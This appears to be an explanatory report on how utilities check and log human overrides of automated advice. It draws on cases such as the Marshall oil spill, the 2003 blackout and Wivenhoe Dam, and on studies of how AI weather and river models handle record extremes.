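Some of the conflict may come from the dates, since a rate can be lower than last year's, steady through the spring and worse by August. Modo's 5% also doesn't imply an official skip rate of 95%, because Modo may not exclude the same units as NESO. Both organisations have a stake in the figures, since NESO has promised to reduce skips and Modo sells research to people who invest in batteries.

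Battery owners lose more sales as the volume of cheap battery energy grows, even if the skip rate stays the same. If that volume doubles, they lose twice as many. NESO's slides show that both this volume and the volume skipped have been rising.

More fundamentally, the skip rate does not measure overrides, because it counts every departure from price order, whether the software or the engineer caused it. If the software recommends a gas plant because a power line is full, and the engineer agrees, a cheaper battery may count as skipped even though nobody overrode the software. To count overrides, NESO would need to record what the software recommended as well as what the engineer did.

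### Flint: digging where the model pointed

Officials failed to treat Flint's water properly, so the city's pipes corroded and residents were exposed to high levels of lead for nearly two years before the problem got adequate attention. The city then had to replace the lead and galvanised pipes that connected homes to the water mains. *ActiveRemediation* (2018), a paper by researchers who helped the city, explains that the main obstacle was not knowing where these pipes were. Federal rules required Flint to keep an inventory of them, but it had not.

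The researchers ranked the homes using a machine-learning model that estimated each home's chance of having a hazardous pipe from facts about the property. Crews dug at selected homes, and the researchers added the results to the data and updated the estimates. This approach, called active learning, sometimes favours a home where the presence of a hazardous pipe is uncertain, because digging there will improve the estimates for similar homes.

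The 2020 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* reports that the city inspected 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, or about 70%. It gives the year as 2007, almost certainly a misprint for 2017. The 70% is the share of inspected homes that needed new pipes, though the survey calls it "accuracy". It doesn't measure how many lead pipes remained at uninspected homes.

The city later stopped following the ranking. In 2018, after a new contractor had taken over and dug without the model, the share was only about 15%, according to Alexis Madrigal's reporting for *The Atlantic*, the source of the survey's figures. A 2019 court settlement committed the city to using the model again. The researchers' paper came out too early to confirm the 15% press figure or to show whether the share recovered after the city returned to the model.

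A good ranking lowers its own later success rate, because crews dig at the likeliest homes first. Officials may well have been wrong to abandon the ranking, but the fall from 70% to 15% is weaker evidence of that than it looks. In a hypothetical city with 20,000 homes, 8,000 of which have lead pipes, crews might follow a model to 9,000 homes and find lead at 6,300 of them, a success rate of 70%. Only 1,700 of the other 11,000 homes would have lead pipes, so crews who chose among them at random would find lead about 15% of the time.

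To tell the two explanations apart, the city would have to compare the homes where crews dug in 2018 with the homes the model would have chosen on the same dates. If the model still listed many homes likely to have lead pipes, ignoring it left families drinking water from those pipes for longer. The city's aim also matters, because a city that has promised to check every home will accept a low success rate. An excavation that finds copper still tells the household that its pipe is safe.

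### Why the override rate isn't enough

In each of these records, the same override rate could mean that staff were catching errors or rejecting good advice. The invented figures below show two utilities with the same override rate.

| | Utility A | Utility B |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of advice | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong advice | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Overrides of wrong advice | 40 | 5 |
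| Overrides of good advice | 20 | 55 |
| Share of wrong advice caught | 80% | 10% |
| Share of good advice rejected | 2.1% | 5.8% |

Staff at both utilities override 6% of advice, but staff at A are a useful safeguard, while staff at B miss nine errors in ten and are mostly a hindrance. To work out whether a check is worth making, a utility needs the catch rate and the false rejection rate, shown in the last two rows. It can't calculate either from overrides alone, because it also has to know how much of the accepted advice was wrong.

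Staff override some automated advice for reasons other than its quality. In California, the volume of direct orders to plants for power priced above the market more than doubled in 2025. The main reason staff logged was testing generating units, many of them new. Someone who saw only the total might have concluded that staff were losing confidence in the software.

### What to put in an override log

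A useful log has an entry for every important piece of advice, including advice that staff accept. Each entry should record the advice, what staff did and why, the outcome, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. PJM accepted the advice it received in its decision of 22 January 2026, and published accounts of the decision supply most of the information such an entry needs.

| Entry | PJM's weekend gas plants |
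|---|---|
| Advice | Forecast of 147,347 MW for Tuesday at 8 a.m. |
| Action | Staff accepted the forecast and called up the plants |
| Reason | Expected cold, uncertain gas supplies, and machinery that may not start in deep cold |
| Outcome | Demand never passed 140,049 MW; the high-voltage system held; $805 million in uplift over ten days |
| Alternative | The cost, and the chance of a shortage, if staff had called up fewer plants or waited |

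The last row is the hardest to fill in, but without it nobody can tell whether the $805 million was mostly waste or mostly a fair price for avoiding blackouts.

PJM and ERCOT say more about what their tools do and how staff prepare than about how often staff reject the advice. ERCOT's machine-learning forecasts average the results of seven models, and a log should save each model's result as well as the average. Otherwise, an operator who departs from the average by 2,000 MW may look reckless even if two of the models gave results close to the operator's figure. If ERCOT adopts the language model it has proposed for emergencies, it would also have to save the exact wording of each answer, since asking again might not reproduce it.

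CAISO staff already log every adjustment, and CAISO collects its size, the reason for it and any alternatives they considered. But CAISO attributes most adjustments to "load and resource deviations", a category broad enough to include a failed power plant, a cloudy afternoon and a poor forecast. A reason is more useful if an auditor can check whether it was correct, as with "Solar output will be 900 MW below forecast by 5 p.m."

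The reason for an override also determines how to judge its result. If an operator raises a forecast because it looks too low, an auditor can compare the original and adjusted forecasts with actual demand. That comparison is unfair if the operator raised the forecast to secure spare capacity, because the operator did not expect the extra demand to appear. California's evening adjustments would look like serious mistakes nearly every day if they were judged as forecasts.

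### Estimating what would have happened

The right method for judging an override depends on the decision. For market software, a utility can save the inputs and rerun the software without the adjustment. CAISO's 2022 study examined the effects of adjustments in more than 650 runs of the 15-minute market, covering 19 days. Adding demand led to more imports and more power from plants inside California, but the mix varied widely. The increase in imports through the shared western market ranged from zero to the full size of the adjustment. These results show how the adjustments changed supply, but not whether the grid needed the extra power. Finding that out would require simulating what could have gone wrong each evening.

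When an engineer skips a battery, the auditor could compare its price with that of the unit used instead, then check whether the battery had enough charge and whether the grid could have carried its power. In a city like Flint, crews could dig at a small random sample of homes that the model ranks low. Most of these digs would find nothing, but they are the only direct way to learn what the model misses.

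Overrides that guard against rare, expensive failures need an especially long record to evaluate. Suppose a utility makes an adjustment every evening, which prevents one $50 million shortage every ten years. At $10,000 an evening, the adjustments would cost about $36.5 million over ten years, so they would be worth making. At $20,000 an evening, they would cost $73 million, more than the shortage itself. In nine years out of ten, an auditor with only that year's records would see no prevented shortage in either case, and all 365 adjustments would look like waste.

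Nobody could examine every entry this closely. At the rates of spring 2018, CAISO staff had adjustments in place for about 4,600 of the 15-minute periods in a quarter. A utility could log everything automatically and have someone study a random sample of overrides and acceptances, along with every decision from days of extreme weather. That person should see the advice and the information available at the time before learning the outcome. Otherwise a sensible decision followed by bad luck will look like a mistake. Staff who expect to be judged that way will learn to follow the software, because fewer people ask questions when staff accept its advice.

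## Accident investigations: checks that failed

After a serious accident, investigators produce something close to a complete override log. They collect the alarms, phone recordings and control settings, and work out what each person knew at each decision. The best-documented utility cases involve conventional software rather than machine learning, but the staff faced a similar problem. They had to decide whether to act on a program's result when they couldn't easily see how the program had calculated it.

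These cases are less informative about errors specific to AI, such as language models making up false answers. Thorough investigations are also slow. The official report on the pipeline spill described below took two years, and an appeal court was still ruling on Brisbane's 2011 flood more than ten years later. If AI advice played a part in a utility accident in 2025 or 2026, a full account may not appear for years.

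### The Marshall oil spill

On 25 July 2010, the pipeline company Enbridge was shutting down Line 6B, which carries crude oil across Michigan, for a planned ten-hour stop. At 5:58 p.m. the pipe split open in a wetland near Marshall. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), reconstructs what the control room operators did next.

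Staff running the line from Edmonton, Canada, received several pressure alarms within seconds, and about three minutes later a severe alarm from the leak detection software, which looks for oil missing from the line. A specialist in this software told the operator that the cause was column separation, a bubble of vapour in a pipe that isn't full. Column separation is common when a line starts or stops, and on a control-room screen it looks much like a leak. The leak alarm then cleared, as these alarms do after any shutdown because the oil stops moving, and this eased the operators' concern.

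The night shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and the leak alarm returned within ten minutes. A company rule required staff to stop pumping if they couldn't resolve the problem in ten minutes, but they continued for about an hour. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, while the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. The operator told a colleague that the line had either drained during the shutdown or was leaking.

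Staff tried again at 7:20 a.m. and pumped for another half hour. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the 843,444 gallons that escaped. At 11:17 a.m., just after a manager had agreed to a third restart, a worker from a local gas and electricity company phoned to report oil in a creek. Enbridge began closing valves around the rupture within about a minute, more than 17 hours after the pipe had split. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the cleanup cost more than $767 million.

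People were in the loop throughout, and they dismissed a correct alarm. They showed the opposite of automation bias towards the software, but they trusted the analyst too much. His job was to judge whether the alarm was valid, but NTSB found that he also supplied the explanation and proposed the restart, and that the supervisor deferred to him. A language model that explains alarms to operators could end up in the same position, and staff might use its false explanation to dismiss a correct alarm.

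The night shift's analyst had some reason to doubt the software. During the first restart he realised that nobody had adjusted it for a closed pumping station, which may have produced some misleading readings. He later called the leak alarm "false" because column separation makes the software unreliable. That limitation is real, but he assumed that column separation was present when the team still needed to find out whether it was. He could have dismissed any further alarm on the same assumption.

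Operators already had the authority to stop the flow without fear of punishment, but no rule required them to test the analyst's explanation against an independent source. Several such sources were available. The land around Marshall is fairly flat, whereas column separation usually occurs where the elevation changes. Leak alarms had been rare on this line, and the pressure at Marshall had fallen to zero and stayed there.

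Enbridge also had a maintenance shop in Marshall. An employee there confirmed the spill 24 minutes after the phone call, though by then the caller had said roughly where to look. An hour before the call, a shift lead had asked whether to send someone to walk along the line. A regional manager thought it unnecessary because he expected people to smell a rupture and nobody had phoned the company. Residents had been calling the emergency number about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but the dispatchers never contacted Enbridge.

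An inspection would have been worthwhile even if a leak had seemed unlikely. As an invented example, suppose keeping the line shut for another day costs $1 million and restarting a ruptured line costs $500 million. Waiting a day for an inspection is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of a rupture is above one in 500. The NTSB criticised Enbridge's procedures for not ensuring that staff always ruled out a leak first.

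The ten-minute rule could have limited the damage without anyone having to diagnose the problem. An operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. They had seen many alarms that turned out to be column separation, so stopping must often have seemed a waste of time. A rule like this protects people only if staff follow it every time, even though stopping will often prove unnecessary.

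An earlier human check had also failed, by introducing an error. In 2005, the inspection company PII analysed data from a crack-detecting tool that had travelled through the pipe. A junior analyst classified the flaw that later split as a cluster of cracks, but a supervisor changed this to a single crack. PII concluded after the accident that the change was wrong. With the original classification, Enbridge would probably have dug up that section in 2005.

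Correcting such problems takes time. When Canada's pipeline regulator checked the Edmonton control room, Enbridge had still not fully implemented many of the improvements it had reported (National Energy Board, 2013).

### The 2003 blackout

In the Marshall accident, staff explained away alarms that were working. In Ohio on 14 August 2003, the alarms stopped without anyone in the control room knowing. The blackout that followed left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

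*August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes an alarm failure at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the utility's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had not set up the system to warn operators if the alarms failed, though it could have. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in good condition.

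The rest of the system kept collecting accurate measurements, so operators who knew about the failure could have found most of the information they needed by searching through the screens by hand. This would have been slow, and it soon became harder. The main server failed at 2:41, and the stalled program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds then took up to 59 seconds. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

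The servers had automatically paged the computer support staff when they failed, but the staff didn't tell the operators. At 3:08 the support staff restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every program running, but the alarm function was still frozen. The staff could have discovered this by asking the operators whether alarms were coming through again.

Phone calls gave FirstEnergy's operators an independent way to check their information. At 2:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a FirstEnergy line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of it. Later calls, including some from FirstEnergy's own field staff, also conflicted with what the operators believed. The operators discounted these reports because they relied on outdated information from a broken tool. They should have used the reports to check whether the tool was working.

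MISO, which oversaw the regional grid's reliability, might have provided another check. It had a state estimator, software that combines measurements from across the grid into a single picture of its condition. If the software has the wrong information about which lines are in service, the measured flows won't match its model and it can't reach a solution. At 2:02 p.m. a line belonging to another Ohio utility touched a tree and disconnected. The disconnection had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid, but it contributed to the estimator's failure, and MISO couldn't fully identify the danger at FirstEnergy until 4:04. Monitoring tools at two organisations were therefore out of action at the same time, for different reasons.

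When FirstEnergy lost a major line at 3:05, its grid could no longer withstand some further failures without dangerous overloads. A simulation of the grid without that line would have shown this, but FirstEnergy didn't run one, partly because its staff didn't know the line was out.

The check failed because staff had no warning that the tool had failed. A demand forecast could fail unnoticed in a similar way if its weather feed stopped and the model kept producing plausible figures from old data. A utility could display the age of the newest input beside each forecast and remove the forecast when the input is too old. It could also send a test alarm every few minutes and alert staff if the alarm doesn't arrive. Without such warnings, staff won't know when to switch to the fallback that official guidance recommends.

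NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. This seems right for the alarms. The operators on duty made mistakes, but whoever decided to run the alarm system without a failure warning had made a mistake much earlier, with plenty of time to think.

### Wivenhoe Dam

At Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, the tools were working and the engineers knew that heavy rain might come, but it was hard to decide how far to act on an uncertain forecast. The dam both stores drinking water and holds back floods, so keeping it full for supply leaves less space for floodwater. Its operating manual ranked three aims during a flood: protecting the dam from collapse, then preventing urban flooding, then keeping rural bridges above water. Engineers chose a strategy largely by predicting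 how high the water behind the dam would rise.

They had two main kinds of rainfall forecast, neither of which gave probabilities. One covered the next 24 hours and gave a range for the area above the dams, such as 30–50 mm. The other extended further ahead and combined forecasts from several countries.

The engineers met on the afternoon of 9 January 2011. Their note recorded a forecast that the rain would move south, which could greatly increase flows in the rivers that join below the dam. But they based their estimate of the water still to come into the dams on rain that had already fallen. They kept releases at about 1,400 cubic metres a second, low enough to keep two major bridges open. Two days later, water entered the dam at up to 11,561 cubic metres a second, and they had to make very large releases to protect it. Parts of Brisbane and the nearby city of Ipswich flooded.

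The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry's *Final report* (2012) found that the dam's engineers had not complied with the manual. According to Claims Journal (2012), the inquiry found that they had used the wrong release strategy in the lead-up to the flood. Water Power Magazine reported that Seqwater, the dam's owner, had already called reports of a breach "inaccurate and unfounded". A later review for Queensland's Crime and Misconduct Commission noted that the inquiry did not criticise the engineers' eventual move to the strategy that put the dam's safety first.

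Thousands of flood victims sued Seqwater, the state of Queensland and SunWater, a company that provided flood management services, and won at trial. In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court of New South Wales attributed 39–51% of the peak flow just upstream of the city to releases from the dam. The judge found that the engineers had systematically failed to apply a manual they had written themselves, and did not accept that they had made reasonable mistakes under pressure. In *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the New South Wales Court of Appeal overturned the finding against Seqwater. The other two defendants had settled by then.

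Both courts held that the engineers had to use rainfall forecasts in their calculations as well as rain on the ground. They disagreed, among other things, about how to predict the water level. The trial judge read the manual as requiring engineers to assume that they would release no water during the forecast period. The appeal judges used a simple example to show why this was odd. If 500 cubic metres of water a second flow into the dam for four days and the same amount flows out, the level doesn't change. But on the trial judge's reading, the engineers would have to add about 172,000 megalitres to the dam's predicted contents, and might have to adopt a strategy for urban flooding when nobody expected any. Most of the trial judge's findings of negligence depended on the no-release assumption.

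The courts also applied different legal standards. The trial judge asked what a reasonably competent flood engineer would have done. The appeal judges held that a public authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. Under that standard, a departure from the manual was not necessarily a breach. They thought the engineer on duty on 9 January should have changed strategy before the afternoon meeting, but that waiting was not unreasonable enough to make Seqwater liable. The ruling therefore doesn't show that the engineers handled the forecasts well.

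The engineers lacked a clear rule for uncertain forecasts. Under the manual, they had to use the "best forecast rainfall", but deciding how much weight to give it took considerable judgement. A clearer rule would have specified how many days ahead to look, which part of the forecast range to plan for, and whether to count planned releases. The engineers had to settle all three points during a flood, while judges who had months to study the manual disagreed about whether to count planned releases.

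A simple rule telling engineers to release water early would not have been safe. About half of the river's catchment lies below the dam, and water from the dam takes roughly 16 hours to reach the gauge just upstream of the city. If the forecast rain fell below the dam instead of above it, an early release could add to the flood. *The optimisation study of the operation of Wivenhoe Dam*, which compares the 2009 manual with a later proposed framework, recommends restoring risk management principles to the manual.

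### Hindsight and the checks nobody investigates

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it really was, once you know that it happened. Someone who knows about the oil in the creek will read every alarm at Marshall as an obvious warning, but the staff had seen many similar alarms end harmlessly.

The appeal judges in the Wivenhoe case tried to guard against this bias by listing what people knew only afterwards. Brisbane would have had some flooding even if the dam had released nothing, and every alternative the plaintiffs' expert proposed also needed large releases on 11 January. On 7 January and for most of 9 January, it wasn't clear that the city would flood at all.

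Criticism is less likely to be distorted by hindsight when it rests on what people said or what a rule required before anyone knew the outcome. The Marshall operator said during the first restart that the line might be leaking, and the ten-minute rule existed long before the accident.

Another limitation, even of careful accident reports, is that they cover checks that failed and leave out nearly all those that worked. Suppose that over ten years, staff at one pipeline company respond correctly to the alarms for 98 of 100 leaks, and staff at another respond correctly for two of four. Investigators would have two serious accidents to study at each company, although the first caught 98% of its leaks and the second 50%.

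The same problem affects explanations of why a check failed. The NTSB found that Enbridge had trained its control-room staff individually but never as a team, and pointed to similar weaknesses in the response to a gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, later in 2010. Poor teamwork probably contributed. To learn how much, researchers would need to know how many companies also train staff only individually but have had no accident.

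Successful checks are hard to count because they leave little evidence. If an operator stops a pipeline and there is no leak, the company loses a few hours of deliveries. If there is a leak, the spill may be too small to attract a major investigation. Failures to follow procedure are easier to count because they appear in ordinary operating records. Before July 2010, Enbridge could have checked how often staff pumped for more than ten minutes with an unresolved leak alarm. Most of those cases presumably ended harmlessly and so would not have appeared in an accident report.

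## Tests of AI forecasts on rare events

Forecasting models have few record floods and freezes to learn from, just as investigators have few serious accidents. A flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year has about a 67% chance (0.99^40) of being absent from a 40-year record, so a river model trained on that record will probably have no example of the flood that matters most.

A model that forecasts rare events is hard to test because there are so few events to test it on. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure (0.99^300), so by the usual 95% standard, 300 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%. A daily forecast completes 300 trials in under a year, but one river would take about 30,000 years to produce 300 floods of a size that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year.

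Researchers get more cases of rare events by pooling data from thousands of places, but these cases add less evidence than the same number of separate events would. One heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring grid squares, the cells into which weather models divide the map. A model that forecasts the heatwave wrongly will be wrong in all of them.

### How a good average hides bad extremes

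A demand forecast that is wrong by 2,000 MW on 363 days of the year and by 10,000 MW on the two coldest would have an average error of 2,044 MW. A new model that is wrong by 1,900 MW on the ordinary days and by 20,000 MW on the two coldest would have an average error of 1,999 MW. The new model looks better by that measure, but its error is twice as large on the days when the grid is most at risk.

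Training can lead a model to understate extremes. Many AI weather models are trained to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of everything that could follow from today's weather. If tomorrow has a 20% chance of being −20°C and an 80% chance of being −10°C, the best forecast by this measure is −12°C. If the severe cold arrives, that forecast is 8°C too warm.

Smoothing also improves a model's score when a storm's track is uncertain. If the model predicts a sharp storm 100 km from the right place, the error counts twice, once where the storm was forecast and once where it happened. A blurred area of moderate wind scores better. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of weather models backed by the World Meteorological Organization, describes this effect and lists a bias towards weak tropical cyclones among the known faults of AI models.

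### The records of 2018 and 2020

In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on record heat, cold and wind. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind in a grid square went beyond anything seen there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the models' training period. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020 alone.

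One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European weather centre ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. Over all of 2020, the AI models mostly did better than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, whereas HRES's temperature errors stayed nearly constant. The pattern was the same in the 2018 comparison, which did not include FuXi.

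Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to extrapolate, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They also found that the AI models tended to err on the same events, possibly because the models were trained on the same data.

The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. Outside experts quoted in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) pointed out that the study was limited to an older generation of AI models, which give a single forecast, and did not cover extreme rainfall.

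### The retests of October 2026

Two papers from October 2026 dispute the explanation. HRES simulates one possible future, so in the example above it could produce −20°C. The AI models in the study estimate the average, −12°C. If researchers look only at days when −20°C occurred, even a perfect forecast of the average will seem too warm, and the error will grow as they select more extreme days.

Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by also selecting cases in which the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record. HRES still did better. That result is harder to attribute to selection, although this test scores each model on different cases.

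Whichever side is right, a grid operator who relies on one of these single forecasts will tend to underestimate record cold. The remedy, however, depends on the explanation. If smoothing is the problem, a model that gives a range of outcomes may solve it.

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of dozens of forecasts called members. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, on records set over land in 2022. Their scores penalised both false alarms and missed records.

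| Type of record | AI ensembles against IFS-ENS, two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% better | 2–10% better |
| Cold | 34–41% better | 9–17% better |
| Wind | Three 16–19% better, one 29% worse | Three better, one worse |

At two days ahead, about 99% of the improvement in record-heat forecasts from Google's WeatherNext 2 came from cases in which no record occurred. Fewer false alarms save money, but they don't show that the model gives better warning of a record.

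The result for cold is more useful to operators in winter. In the cases where temperatures fell furthest below the old record, WeatherNext 2's error score was about half that of IFS-ENS. But there were only 203 such cases, and many may have come from the same few cold spells.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were above every member of the numerical ensemble IFS-ENS, compared with 9–17% for the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2, depending on the lead time. In those cases, someone relying on the ensemble would have had no sign that such a temperature was possible. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above every IFS-ENS member even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier.

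Results at weather stations were much closer. In forecasts made about three days ahead, 62–63% of station records were above every IFS-ENS member, compared with 50–52% for the two AI ensembles, so even the better models missed about half the records. This is probably partly because a forecast for a grid square averages over hills and coasts, while a station measures one spot. A utility should test forecasts at the stations nearest its customers before relying on the global results.

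A simple statistical correction also closed much of the gap. Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics-based IFS-ENS using its errors from 2018 and 2019, which cut the share of missed records from 39–45% to 9–16%. The corrected version predicted records too often and still scored worse than the AI ensembles overall. Even so, a utility that already corrects its physics-based forecasts may gain less from switching to AI than the comparison with uncorrected forecasts suggests.

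The ranking of the models also depended partly on which reference data Wessel and colleagues treated as the truth. They used two standard reconstructions of the weather of 2022. One contained 622,799 record-breaking cases and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

Wessel and colleagues defined records by the years 1979–2017, but Van Velthoven and colleagues report that Google trained the WeatherNext 2 version behind the 2022 forecasts on data up to 2021. If both papers used that version, some of Wessel and colleagues' "records" may have been within the range of its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only weather beyond the extremes of 1979–2021. Even then, the training data may include weather from other places that resembles a local record.

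### Cyclones and withheld storms

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. On 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable forecasts, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the storm's position better than IFS-ENS about 90% of the time. However, it underestimated peak winds, and its range of outcomes was not well calibrated. An electricity company could use such a forecast to decide where to send repair crews, but might underestimate how many lines would come down.

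Part of the problem is that the training data are too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, addressed this by also training a model on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its average position error was 230 km for five-day forecasts, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It also predicted wind strength better than a specialised American hurricane model. The evaluation is by the model's developers at Google and co-authors from the US National Hurricane Center, so an outside test would be useful.

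The new model can also produce 1,000 ensemble members instead of the usual 50. Even if the model is perfect, an outcome with a 1% chance has about a 60% chance of appearing in none of 50 members. With 1,000 members it would almost certainly appear. More members don't help if the model can't produce the outcome.

The most direct way to test extrapolation is to remove extreme events from the training data, then see whether the model can predict them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with the strongest tropical cyclones. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026), the model could not forecast Category 5 storms, the highest class, after learning only from weaker ones.

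Tsao and colleagues ran a similar test on their model, StormGen, which generates the rest of a rainstorm from its first hours. They withheld 96 of the most extreme storm periods in southeast Texas, including Hurricane Harvey. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the versions StormGen generated came within a factor of 1.25 of both the storm's actual duration and its peak rainfall.

StormGen generated 64 versions of Hurricane Harvey from a single hour of rain. Over two Houston watersheds, the median version produced 268 mm of rain in 24 hours, 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data. The reference total was within the range of the 64 versions.

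StormGen's success is consistent with the earlier failure because its task was easier. The researchers had it generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict that one is coming. StormGen is therefore better evidence that AI can generate plausible extremes than that it can predict them.

The newer ensembles forecast record temperatures and cyclone tracks better, but several weaknesses still need to be retested. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record, and suggest more experiments that withhold extremes from training. Encouragingly, GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because similar extremes had occurred in other regions. But one success can't show how often a model would miss such a storm.

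### River models with a ceiling

Some AI models of river flow cannot predict flows above a fixed maximum, however much rain falls. Hydrologists often predict river flow with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes daily weather in sequence and retains information from earlier days. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained one on data from 196 Swiss river basins. They calculated that it could never predict a flow above 73 mm a day (enough water to cover the basin to that depth), even though its training data included a flood of 183 mm a day.

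The ceiling comes from how the network calculates its answer. It has 64 memory cells, and it passes the value in each through a function called tanh, which turns any number, however large, into one between −1 and 1. It then multiplies the result by a "gate" between 0 and 1. The prediction is a weighted sum of the 64 results, plus a constant:

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₆₄h₆₄

Each cell's output h is between −1 and 1, so the predicted flow can't exceed the constant b plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, a network with three cells, weights of 20, 15 and −10, and a constant of 5 can never predict more than 50. The ceiling probably ended up below the largest flood because training sets the weights, and most training days have low or moderate flow.

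The Swiss model also went wrong before reaching its ceiling. Baste and colleagues took 201 dates of heavy rain in 25 basins and replaced the rain with amounts expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. As the rain increased, the LSTM turned a smaller share of it into river flow, although the share should normally rise as the ground fills with water. The network's gates kept information about the added rain out of its memory, so the prediction hardly responded to the extra rain.

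A hybrid model, in which a neural network sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model, did not have this ceiling. On ordinary test data, however, the LSTM scored 0.84 and the hybrid 0.79, where 1 is perfect, so a flood agency that chose by average score would pick the LSTM despite its ceiling.

LSTMs can still be useful for floods. Baste and colleagues describe an earlier test that withheld large floods from training, in which an LSTM did better than one conventional model on the most extreme events and only slightly worse than another. In the Swiss study, larger networks and more varied training data helped but did not guarantee realistic results.

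Unlike most weaknesses of AI models, a fixed ceiling on predictions can be calculated in advance from the model's weights. Suppose an agency closes a floodgate when the predicted flow passes 90 mm a day. A model with a ceiling of 73 mm a day could never trigger the closure, and an engineer could discover this before the agency bought the model. Other designs may have no fixed ceiling. The soft cap in the weather models, by contrast, is a pattern in their errors, and nobody has calculated a limit from their weights.

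### From the weather to the demand forecast

A demand model can add its own errors to those in the weather forecast. In deep cold, heat pumps often switch to backup electric heaters that use much more power. Each further degree of cold can then add more demand than the last, and a model trained mainly on mild winters may miss the change.

Three winter storms show how differently demand forecasts can fail. The figures for Uri and Elliott are rounded.

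| Storm | Forecast | Demand | Main reasons for the gap | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uri, Texas, February 2021 | 67,000 MW in ERCOT's extreme planning case for the winter | 77,000 MW, ERCOT's estimate of demand without disconnections | Cold far beyond the planning case, and widespread electric heating | Disconnected customers |
| Elliott, PJM, December 2022 | 127,000 MW for 23 December | 135,000 MW | A very fast drop in temperature on a holiday weekend, with few similar days in the data | Used reserves, paid customers to cut demand and asked the public to save power |
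| Fern, PJM, January 2026 | 147,347 MW, made five days ahead | Never above 140,049 MW | Weather 6°F warmer than forecast, and closed schools and offices | Called up gas plants early |

The table can't show whether forecasting improved between storms, because the Texas figure is a planning case for a whole season while the others are forecasts for particular days. It also doesn't show whether AI predicts demand better than older methods. The demand forecast was not the main cause of the Texas blackouts, since many power plants and gas supplies failed in the cold.

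PJM's forecast was too low during Elliott, when plants were also failing, and too high during Fern. If PJM had responded to Elliott by adding 8,000 MW to every forecast for severe cold, its forecast for Fern would have been more than 15,000 MW too high.

### A second forecast based on physics

KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release about the study of the 2018 and 2020 records, recommends running physics-based and AI forecasts in parallel for high-risk uses. The October retests weaken the claim that the physics-based forecast is better, but there is still reason to run both, because the two kinds of model work differently and are therefore less likely to share an error than two AI models trained on the same data.

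The AI and physics-based ensembles that Wessel and colleagues compared were not fully independent, because both started from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather.

The two methods can also be combined. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe one approach in which an AI forecast steers the large-scale pattern in a physics-based model, which then fills in local detail and extremes. This may give a better forecast, but a utility that replaced both of its sources with one hybrid could no longer see where the two differ.

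### Synthetic extremes

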